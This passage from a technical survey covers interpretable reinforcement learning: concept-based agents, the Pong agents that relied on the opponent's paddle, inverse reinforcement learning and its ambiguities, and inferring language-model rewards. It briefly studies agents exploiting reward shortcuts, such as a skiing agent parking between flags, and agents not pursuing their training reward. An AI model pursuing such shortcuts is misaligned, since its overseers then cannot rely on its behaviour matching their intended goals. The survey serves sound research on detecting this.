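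Those SCoBots got the correct object positions from the game's memory. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced this source with a detector that learns to find objects without labels. In Pong, the detector often missed the ball. In Skiing, it mistook many trees for the player. The next layer can make such errors worse, because it fills in zeros for a missing object, and a rule can't distinguish these from real measurements. Converting the network into rules adds further errors. The table shows average scores for the settings in which the full chain worked best:

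| Object positions | Actions chosen by | Pong | Boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Correct | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Detected | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Detected | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the conversion to rules lowers the score more than the detector does. In Boxing, the conversion lowers the score by only 2 points when the positions are correct, but by 13 when they come from the detector. Each score is an average of only five episodes, so the smaller differences may be noise.

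People can also label the concepts, but this takes a lot of work. *Concept-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Limited to No Human Labels* (Ye, 2024) reduces the number of labels to 500 or fewer in each of three environments by asking people to label only the most informative data.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The SCoBots researchers read the tree of an agent trained on Pong and found that the agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames played by a random agent, the researchers found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They suggest that the agent preferred the paddle because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

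To test this, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and networks that play from the screen image dropped to about the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem in the networks, because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles.

The evidence about the image-based networks comes from the test, since the tree describes a different agent. But a network may fail the test simply because it has never seen a screen without the opponent's paddle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game no harder, yet PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, DQN's fell from 19 to −15, and three other methods ended between −13 and −18. The shortcut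 is therefore common but not inevitable, since IMPALA, which has a different network design, fell only from 9 to 6.

The researchers corrected the SCoBots simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, but this difference is well within the spread between runs. It could also play against the invisible opponent. Unlike the edit to INTERPRETER's Pong program, this change produced a corrected agent. Adding a small reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

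Corrections can have side effects. In Skiing, the researchers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its sideways distance from them. The agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. After they added a reward for speed, it scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −17,098 for random play.

Named concepts also don't always prevent shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on changed versions of 15 games, most easier than the originals. The SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on nine games, which was better than the image-based PPO agents did, but they still did much worse on others. Human players improved on 13 of the 15.

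### EXPIL

SCoBots depend on people to write the relation functions. Sha, Shindo and colleagues (2024), in *EXPIL*, try to find useful predicates in recordings of a trained neural agent. For each action, EXPIL starts with 800 recorded states in which the agent chose that action. Each state lists which objects are present and where they are. A person also supplies two measurements, distance and direction, and one predicate, NotExist, which is true when an object is absent. The method then works as follows:

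1. Divide distance and direction into narrow ranges. Each range gives a candidate predicate, such as "the distance from the enemy to the player is between 4% and 5% of the maximum".
2. Score each candidate for each action, and keep those that are often true when the agent takes the action.
3. Combine the surviving predicates into rules, and keep the best rules.
4. Merge rules that differ only in their ranges into a new, broader predicate. Remove ranges from it until it is rarely true when the agent takes other actions.
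5. Search for rules again with the new predicates, and train the rules' weights on reward, as NUDGE does.

Two scores guide the search. If $S^+$ is the set of states where the agent took the action and $S^-$ the set where it took another, then for a predicate $p$ with truth values between 0 and 1

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{s \in S^+} p(s), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{s \in S^-} \big(1 - p(s)\big)$$

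The corridor shows what these scores can and can't find. The agent goes right five times, once from each of cells 0 to 4, and left twice, from cells 2 and 1. These are the scores of some predicates for going right:

| Predicate | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In any of cells 0 to 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| In cell 0, 2, 3 or 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| In cell 0, 3 or 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| NotExist(key) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

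Merging and removing ranges of position improves one score only by worsening the other. The predicate that solves the problem is NotExist(key), which is true once the agent has picked up the key, and a person supplies it to EXPIL. EXPIL could not have invented the predicate inv, because its candidates describe a single moment and inv requires memory of earlier moments.

Sha and colleagues tested EXPIL on the three small games from the NUDGE experiments. They also ran NUDGE without its task-specific predicates. The last column gives NUDGE's earlier scores with hand-written predicates. Those scores are only roughly comparable with the others because they come from separate experiments.

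| Game | Random play | People | PPO | NUDGE without task predicates | EXPIL | NUDGE with task predicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GetOut | −22.5 | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 17.9 |
| 3Fishes | −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

EXPIL therefore recovers much of what the hand-written predicates contributed. Nobody has to define "close to the enemy" or choose the distance that counts as close. But the rules are harder to read. EXPIL used 27 rules for GetOut, 59 for 3Fishes and 101 for Loot, while NUDGE with hand-written predicates used at most 8 for any of them. Sha and colleagues say they achieved this result with "zero background knowledge", which is an overstatement because EXPIL starts with object positions, two measurements and NotExist.

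### GRAIL

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) starts with named predicates and learns what they should mean in a particular game. In Kangaroo, for example, being "left of" a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching the flags, so "left of" matters while the flags are still further down the slope.

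GRAIL builds on BlendRL, the mixture of weighted rules and a neural network, in which a person writes a formula for the truth value of each predicate. GRAIL replaces each formula with a small neural network whose only inputs are the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects. Training on reward alone might give these networks meanings that no longer fit their names, so a language model first writes a short program for each predicate, giving its ordinary meaning. GRAIL compares each learned predicate with this program on a grid of 49 by 49 offsets and adds the disagreement to the training loss:

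$$L = L_{\text{BlendRL}} + c\left(1 - \eta\,\frac{t}{T}\right) L_{\text{align}}$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is the average disagreement, $c$ is its weight, and $t/T$ is the share of training completed. With $\eta = 1$, the penalty for disagreeing with the language model falls to zero by the end of training.

Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers remove the enemies, switch off the neural policy, fix the rules' weights and reward only major goals. This lets the predicates settle before anything else changes. In the second, they freeze the predicates and train the neural policy and the mixing in the full game.

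The table gives the average return in the simplified games of the first stage. Higher is better, including in Skiing, where all scores are negative.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO network | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |
| Hand-written predicates | 3,683 | 983 | – |
| Claude's programs, unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| GPT-4o's programs, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
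| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |

In Kangaroo, GRAIL scores nearly as well as the hand-written predicates, while the language models' programs and reward alone both score much lower. In the other two games, reward alone does almost as well as the better version of GRAIL and beats the other. The language model's guidance is therefore essential to the score in only one of the three games.

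In the full games, the best agent depends on the measure. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with hand-written predicates. In Seaquest, the agent with hand-written predicates had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all the divers. GRAIL with GPT-4o did so about once per episode.

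With GRAIL, people don't have to write a formula for each spatial predicate in each game. GRAIL still needs a list of predicates, object positions, a version of the game without enemies, and rules, which a language model wrote.

### When the name doesn't fit

The main objection to learned predicates is that their names can misdescribe what they measure. In the Pong tree, "distance between the paddles" meant exactly that because a person had written the function, so the tree revealed the shortcut. If the agent had learned a predicate called "the ball is above the paddle", that predicate might have tracked the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, since the two are almost always at the same height. The rules would then have looked like a description of good play, and the shortcut would have been hidden inside the predicate.

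EXPIL allows a direct check because people can read the definition of every invented predicate. One predicate for GetOut is true when the enemy's distance is between 4% and 8% of the maximum. Sha and colleagues interpret it as a safe jumping distance. Safety isn't part of the definition, though, and the predicate is false when the enemy is closer than 4%, perhaps because the trained agent had usually jumped by then. A reader who knew only the name could easily expect the predicate to be true at those closer distances too.

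The necessity and sufficiency scores don't help choose names for predicates. They measure how often a predicate is true when the agent acts in a certain way, so two predicates that always coincide in the recordings get identical scores. In the corridor, "holds the key" and "has been in cell 0" both score 1.0 on each measure.

GRAIL's predicates are neural networks, so they have no readable definition. But each has only two inputs, so Shindo and colleagues can draw a complete map of where it is true. In Skiing, the map for "left of the flag" covers positions to the left of the flag and slightly uphill from it, which makes sense because a skier has to steer early. Other maps reveal mistakes. In some Kangaroo runs, "left of the ladder" was true beside a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" favoured the top platform even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top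 earns so much reward. These errors mostly occurred when the weight $c$ was too low. Predicates with more inputs are much harder to check this way because they can't be drawn on a flat map.

The alignment loss measures the distance from the ordinary meaning, but it cannot show by itself whether a predicate still fits its name. In Kangaroo, the agents achieved more goals as this distance grew, and they had to move away from the language model's version of "left of the ladder" to play well. A large distance may therefore mean either a useful adaptation or a wrong name, and a person still has to look at the map to tell which. A high return is not a reliable sign that the names fit either. The predicates trained on reward alone did well in Seaquest and Skiing, although nothing in their training tied them to their names.

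Even a complete map or definition may not show what the original agent responds to. The best check is to change the environment so that the agent would behave differently under each possible meaning, as the researchers did with the opponent in Pong. In the corridor, one could move the key from cell 0 to cell 1. An agent that responds to holding the key turns around in cell 1 and reaches cell 5 after five moves, for a return of 0.66. An agent that responds to having been in cell 0 walks one cell further and needs seven moves, for a return of 0.53. Both pick up the key and get through the door, so someone who checks only whether the agent succeeds could easily miss the difference.

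## Inferring the reward an agent pursues

A tree or a set of rules can reproduce every move in the corridor without including the reward for reaching cell 5. But someone who asks why the agent first walks away from the exit probably wants to know its goal. The agent is trying to reach cell 5, and it needs the key to pass the door. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. The behaviour may come from a trained network, an animal, a person or a language model.

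An objective can be much shorter than the policy it leads to. For example, a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, together with the layout of the corridor, determines the best move in all nine states. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, gave this brevity as a reason to infer rewards, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and related work in economics.

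Every IRL method also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent gets from its reward to its actions.

### An agent that makes no mistakes

The simplest assumption is that the agent always acts optimally. A reward function $R$ then explains a policy $\pi$ if no other action would be better in any state:

$$Q^\pi_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

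For a fixed policy, each action value is a weighted sum of rewards. These conditions are therefore linear inequalities, which standard software can solve.

Too many reward functions satisfy the inequalities. In the corridor, changing the size of the reward for cell 5 or adding a small bonus for the key leaves the best policy the same. Even a reward of zero everywhere works, because every action then has the same value and every policy is optimal.

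Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer a reward under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but it works only with clean data. If an agent goes left once and right once in the same state, a reward fits only if it makes both moves equally good.

### Matching features

Pieter Abbeel and Ng took a different approach in 2004. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s,a)$. The return of a policy then depends only on its discounted feature counts:

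$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad \text{return} = \theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

With "picks up the key" and "enters cell 5" as the features, the corridor agent's counts are 0.9 and 0.53. Any policy with the same counts earns the same return, whatever the weights. Matching the counts is therefore enough to imitate the agent, but it doesn't identify the weights, which would explain the agent's behavior.

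Brian Ziebart and colleagues chose among the policies that match the counts by taking the most random one. The idea is to assume nothing about the agent beyond what the data require. Their method, *maximum causal entropy*, amounts to assuming that the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The resulting policy is a softmax of the action values, once those values include the entropy bonus:

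$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q_\theta(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q_\theta(s,a')/\alpha)}$$

The best-fitting weights maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded decisions, $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. Its gradient is proportional to $\mu(\text{recorded}) - \mu(\pi_\theta)$, so if the recorded agent picks up the key more often than the model predicts, the weight on picking up the key rises. Ziebart's group fitted an early version of the method to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample.

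### The Bayesian version

In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir treated the reward as an unknown with a probability distribution. A prior $P(R)$ expresses which rewards are plausible in advance, and the recorded decisions $D$ update it:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_t \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*_R(s_t,a_t))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*_R(s_t,a'))}$$

Here $Q^*_R$ is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally from the next step on. Researchers call such an agent *Boltzmann-rational*. It knows the value of each action but sometimes picks a worse one, and does so less often when $\beta$ or the resulting loss is larger. These random choices are mistakes, and unlike a maximum-entropy agent, it doesn't account for its own randomness when it plans.

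The table shows what this model predicts in the corridor with $\beta = 10$:

| Reward | Chance of going left at the start | Probability of all seven recorded moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero everywhere | 50% | 0.8% |
| 1 for entering cell 5 | 73% | 18% |
| 2 for entering cell 5 | 88% | 54% |
| 1 for entering cell 5, 0.2 for the key | 79% | 21% |
| 1 for entering cell 5 with the key | 73% | 18% |

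The zero reward is no longer a good explanation, because it predicts that the agent chooses actions uniformly at random. The agent's mistakes are also evidence of how much it values things. For example, a bonus for the key leaves the best policy unchanged but makes wrong turns on the way to the key less likely.

Some ambiguity remains. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the recordings can't show whether the agent has strong preferences or chooses its actions carefully. "Enter cell 5" and "enter cell 5 with the key" give identical predictions in every state, so no number of recordings from this corridor would change their relative probabilities from those in the prior.

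### Potential shaping

A larger source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, with zero for the end of the episode, and change the reward of each step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over an episode, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential that it loses on leaving. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy, so the agent has no reason to behave differently.

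Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The corridor's policy has nine numbers, the probability of going left in each of nine states. A reward for each action in each state has 18 numbers, so behaviour leaves nine of them undetermined, and the potentials account for those nine.

If the potential $\Phi(s)$ is the value of the state, the shaped reward is zero for every move the agent makes and negative for every other move. Stepping right at the start, for example, earns a reward of $-0.10$. This reward fits the agent perfectly but explains nothing, because it only restates the policy as penalties for other moves. Rawat and Rust point out a similar solution for softmax policies, where $R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ always fits. Since any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits some reward, a good fit isn't evidence that the agent is pursuing anything.

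Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward each behavioural model leaves. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and a change they call *S′-redistribution*. This change can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, and can alter the reward for outcomes that never occur in any way.

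All the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Assuming that the agent plays perfectly leaves more ambiguity, because rewards that share the same best policies may rank the other policies quite differently. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that nothing constrains the reward in situations the agent has zero probability of reaching.

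### The unlocked door

The rewards "enter cell 5" and "enter cell 5 with the key" differ only when the agent enters cell 5 without the key, which it cannot do while the door is locked. If someone unlocks the door, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. An agent rewarded simply for entering cell 5 goes straight there in three moves, for a return of 0.81. An agent rewarded only for arriving with the key still fetches it first and needs seven moves, for a return of 0.53.

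This test is more informative when the agent goes straight to cell 5 than when it fetches the key. An agent that goes straight there evidently doesn't need to arrive with the key. An agent that fetches the key may be pursuing the key itself, or it may not have detected that the door is open. A network that trained only with a locked door, and whose input doesn't show whether the door is locked, would repeat its old moves whatever its designers rewarded. The test works best on an agent that can see the lock and has trained with the door both locked and open.

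Several works turn this idea into a general method. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can choose any environments needs only on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ of them to determine a reward over $d$ states to within $\epsilon$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing a maximum-entropy agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to several experts who share a reward but act in different environments.

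Unlocking the door changes the outcome of only one move, which is too small a difference for these results to apply. It distinguishes the two rewards but rules out almost none of the shaped versions of either.

### Assumptions that single out one reward

With only one environment, researchers have to restrict the reward in advance. One option is to assume that each state has an *anchor action*, whose reward is already known. This gives one extra equation per state, exactly enough to determine the potentials. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the idea to a broader class of constraints and recovers the reward with standard prediction methods.

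Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can give wrong rewards while the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose the corridor agent really gets 1 for entering cell 5 and 0.2 for picking up the key, and the explainer assumes that going left always pays zero. The agent picks up the key by going left, so this assumption is wrong in one state. The solution is then:

| Move without the key | True reward | Inferred reward |
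| --- | --- | --- |
| Left from cell 1, picking up the key | 0.2 | 0 |
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | −0.038 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0 | −0.034 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0 | −0.031 |
| Right from cell 4, into the door | 0 | −0.015 |

The inferred reward for entering cell 5 is still 1. Anyone who trusted this result would report that the agent is penalized for going right without the key, when it is actually rewarded for picking up the key.

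Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this fixes the reward up to a constant if $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ can be the same for all actions in every state only when the potential $\Phi$ is constant. The corridor meets this condition because left and right would have to lead to equal potentials in each state, and these equalities link all the states. But even this strong assumption doesn't settle whether the agent needs the key, because the state "cell 5 without the key" never occurs.

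Adversarial IRL, or AIRL, builds a similar assumption into its training. It trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's and splits the network's output into a reward and a shaping term. Justin Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 that the reward part is correct up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. An earlier method, GAIL, also learns to distinguish expert from learner but doesn't separate the shaping term. When Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, a GAIL policy failed completely, but the robot could learn a new crawling gait with the AIRL reward.

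### Goals and mistakes

All of these results assume that the behavioural model is known. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the model and the reward can't both be learned from the same recordings without further assumptions, because any behaviour fits several combinations of model and reward.

The corridor agent might want to enter cell 5 and plan well, or it might want to avoid cell 5 but always choose the worst action for that goal. Both explanations predict exactly the same moves, because the second reverses the sign of both the reward and the planning. The agent might also want nothing and follow a fixed rule of going left until it has the key and then right. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably help, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the description and the fixed rule is short too. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing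 that degenerate solutions always remain if the learner prefers the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model.

Someone explaining a trained agent may have evidence beyond its behaviour. For example, if a network computes action values and the program always picks the action with the highest value, the explainer can rule out that the agent is deliberately choosing the worst action. Such evidence is harder to get about people.

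A behavioural model that is only roughly right may also be good enough. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats the question of how much error a method can tolerate as crucial, since no model of human behaviour will be perfect. Skalse and Abate's answer depends on the kind of error:

- **Wrong $\beta$ or $\alpha$.** This is harmless. The inferred reward changes only in size and still ranks all policies correctly.
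- **Wrong pattern of mistakes.** The Boltzmann-rational model still finds the right best policies if the agent gives every action some chance and its most probable actions are the best ones.
- **Any mistake by an agent assumed to be perfect.** There are no guarantees.
- **Wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities.** Even a tiny error can lead to a very different reward, under all three behavioural models.

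Potential shaping explains why the discount matters so much. Suppose an agent gets 1 for entering cell 5, loses 900 for entering cell 3 without the key, and gains 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount of 0.9, the 1,000 comes one step later and is worth exactly 900 on entry, so the loss and gain cancel and the agent behaves as it would without them. With a discount of 0.91, the 1,000 is worth 910. Each visit then gives the agent a net reward of 10, and the best policy is to step in and out of cell 3 forever.

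An explainer who watched the agent with the 0.9 discount couldn't rule this reward out. But a method biased toward small rewards would be unlikely to return it, and Skalse and Abate's results concern the worst case. They also prove that small changes in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they note are unlikely in practice.

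### Making an inferred reward readable

An inferred reward can be as opaque as the agent. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. The inferred reward function improved route recommendations by 16–24%, but nobody can read its 360 million parameters as an account of what travellers want.

One solution is to restrict the form of the reward. Tom Bewley and Freddy Lecue proposed writing rewards as decision trees, which they learned from people's choices between pairs of recordings. In the corridor, such a tree needs only to test whether the agent has entered cell 5, giving a reward of 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. The reader still has to work out the agent's behaviour from the reward by planning a route that includes the key.

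Since many rewards lead to the same behaviour, an explainer can also pick the easiest one to read. Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave suggested simplifying a learned reward in this way before displaying it. In the table of wrong anchors above, shaping could replace the four small penalties with a single bonus of 0.2 for the key. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly looks for a reward with few changes or few features among all those that fit.

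In general, the simplified reward is equivalent to the original only for the same discount and environment. If the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, they stay equivalent when the transition probabilities change, but not when the discount changes. The simplest reward may also differ from the one used to train the agent. If the designers had trained the agent with four small penalties, the single bonus would be easier to read but would not be the reward they used.

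### Rewards written as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a Python function that takes a state and returns a number. The method works as follows:

1. The language model looks at recordings of an expert and writes several candidate functions.
2. Each function gets a score for how well it separates the expert's states from those of a random agent.
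3. The language model sees states that a function rates wrongly and rewrites the code. The best functions survive, and this step repeats.
4. In some tasks, a new agent trains on the best function. Its states join the non-expert examples, which exposes loopholes, and the search continues.

The score is the one that AIRL uses:

$$\text{fitness}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

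On 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with tasks such as going to a red ball, eight expert recordings per task were enough to learn reward functions that perfectly separated expert from non-expert states, even in new recordings. The researchers then used PPO to train new agents on these rewards. The table compares their success rates with those of agents trained on the true reward and agents trained on rewards from GAIL, which used 2,000 expert recordings per task.

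| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object by location | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| All tasks together | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

On most tasks, agents trained with GRACE's reward did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. In the matching-door task, however, they succeeded less than half as often, even though GRACE's reward function separated the recorded states perfectly. The function may assign the wrong reward to states that only a new agent reaches, or it may be correct but hard to learn from.

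With GRACE's reward, a simulated one-legged hopper achieved a return of 2,143, fairly close to the 2,212 it achieved with the true reward. A simulated humanoid reached 5,809 with GRACE, while GAIL and AIRL with 200 recordings both exceeded 6,500. The researchers suspect that language models are poor at processing the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. Finding a reward for one of these robots took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

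GRACE also generated reward functions for stopwatch and timer tasks in an Android clock app, using 8 to 12 demonstrations of each. These functions separated the recorded states perfectly too, but the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, so a function could score well just by recognising the clock app.

The experiments show that GRACE's rewards can train capable agents, but they don't test whether the rewards explain the expert. In BabyAI, for example, the researchers counted only the last state of each expert recording as a positive example, because episodes end on success. They therefore gave the search the states in which the expert reached its goal. In the corridor, the last state would be "cell 5 with the key", and a function that tests only for the cell could score as well as one that tests for both the cell and the key.

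When a correct reward is hard to learn from, GRACE can also have the language model rewrite it so that it rises steadily along the expert's path. This helped agents learn to open two doors. But some terms in the rewritten code only guide the learner, so a reader can't assume that every term describes something the expert wanted.

### Reading a reward for fraud

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a readable reward to model human behaviour in records from the payment company Ant International. The state is the history of payments and their outcomes, and an action is the next payment, including its card, device, amount and timing.

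The reward is a weighted sum of named features. Some combine the last outcome with the next action, such as switching cards but keeping the device after a rejection. The method alternates between training a policy on the current reward and adjusting the weights to reduce

$$\theta \cdot (\mu(\text{policy}) - \mu(\text{fraudsters})) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of each feature. A weight rises if the fraudsters show the feature more often than the policy does. The second term keeps the weights small, which also helps choose among the many rewards that would fit.

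To analyse a real sequence of payments, the researchers compare the reward of each payment with the average reward of 64 alternatives. A run of payments whose rewards stay above this average is worth examining. In one case, someone quickly retried the same amount on several cards and then retried a lower amount. The researchers turned this pattern into a rule, which matched 3.95% of the sequences that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment.

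The company also used the trained policy to generate artificial fraud for training its detectors. In a 30-day live test, the two detectors caught 3.19 and 2.84 percentage points more of the fraud when flagging the riskiest 2% of payments. They found 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented losses of $9,738. This is evidence that the policy generates useful examples, but it doesn't show that the reward captures the fraudsters' aims.

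Fraudsters presumably want money, but the features describe their habits. Saying that someone switches cards after a rejection because their reward favours doing so only restates the policy, much like the corridor reward made of fines. Such a reward can still help an analyst find suspicious payments, but it is a weak basis for predicting what fraudsters would do if the payment system changed.

### The training reward and the agent's aim

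With an artificial agent, the explainer often already knows the reward used in training. Reward decomposition makes use of this knowledge. The agent learns a separate action value for each named part of the reward:

$$R = \sum_c R_c, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the corridor's door is unlocked and the agent trains with 1 for entering cell 5 and 0.5 for picking up the key. At the start, its values are:

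| Action | From cell 5 | From the key | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The agent goes left because the 0.45 it expects from the key outweighs the 0.28 it loses by reaching cell 5 later. Decomposition takes these two parts of the reward and their sizes as given, whereas IRL would have to infer them from behaviour, and it shows how they are traded off in a particular choice.

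But an agent may not pursue its training reward. Training favours policies that earn reward in the situations that occur during training. If the door is always locked during training, "enter cell 5" and "enter cell 5 with the key" give the same reward at every step, so the training reward doesn't favour either aim. What the network learns then depends on factors such as its design, its inputs and which pattern is easier to learn.

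The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle are a real example. A reward for staying level with that paddle would probably have explained much of their play in the normal game. The training reward alone would not have predicted their losses when the opponent stood still.

The agent's own action values don't settle which reward it pursues either. If they are accurate, subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of an action gives the reward for that step. In the corridor, this gives 0 for going left at the start and 1 for entering cell 5. This removes the ambiguity caused by shaping, because shaping would change the values. But the network learned these values by predicting the training reward, so the calculation only recovers that reward in the situations the network has learned about.

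*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* makes a similar distinction. It covers how to specify and learn good rewards, but not *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. It adds that inner alignment may be the bigger problem.

An agent may also have no aim that carries over to new situations. A network that has learned only to go left without the key and right with it fits both rewards perfectly in the original corridor. In the mirrored corridor, it would get stuck at the locked door, which no agent planning for either reward would do.

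## Inferring what a language model was trained to favour

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also an agent, so the same methods can infer what its training rewarded. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a model that continues "The color of the sky" with "is", after which the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is". All the randomness is in the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

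A language model usually receives its reward at the end of a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outsiders rarely have access to the reward model, and even its developers can't tell from its weights which responses it scores highly.

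### One decision per prompt

Since each new state is only the old text with a token added, one can treat the whole response as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) leaves out the transitions for single-turn dialogue. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one choice per situation and an immediate reward.

This removes some of the worst problems of inverse reinforcement learning. An explainer can't assume the wrong transition probabilities or discount if there are none. Potential shaping also has little room left. Of all the potentials, only $-\Phi(x)$ for the prompt $x$ remains, so behaviour determines the reward of each response up to a constant that may differ between prompts. (The transitions return when a model uses tools or holds a longer conversation.)

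Training also starts from an existing model, and it usually includes a penalty for moving away from that model. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $y$ is the response. This is the softmax of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, weighted by the starting model. Solving for the reward gives

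$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta$ is 1:

| Response | Before training | After training | Log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
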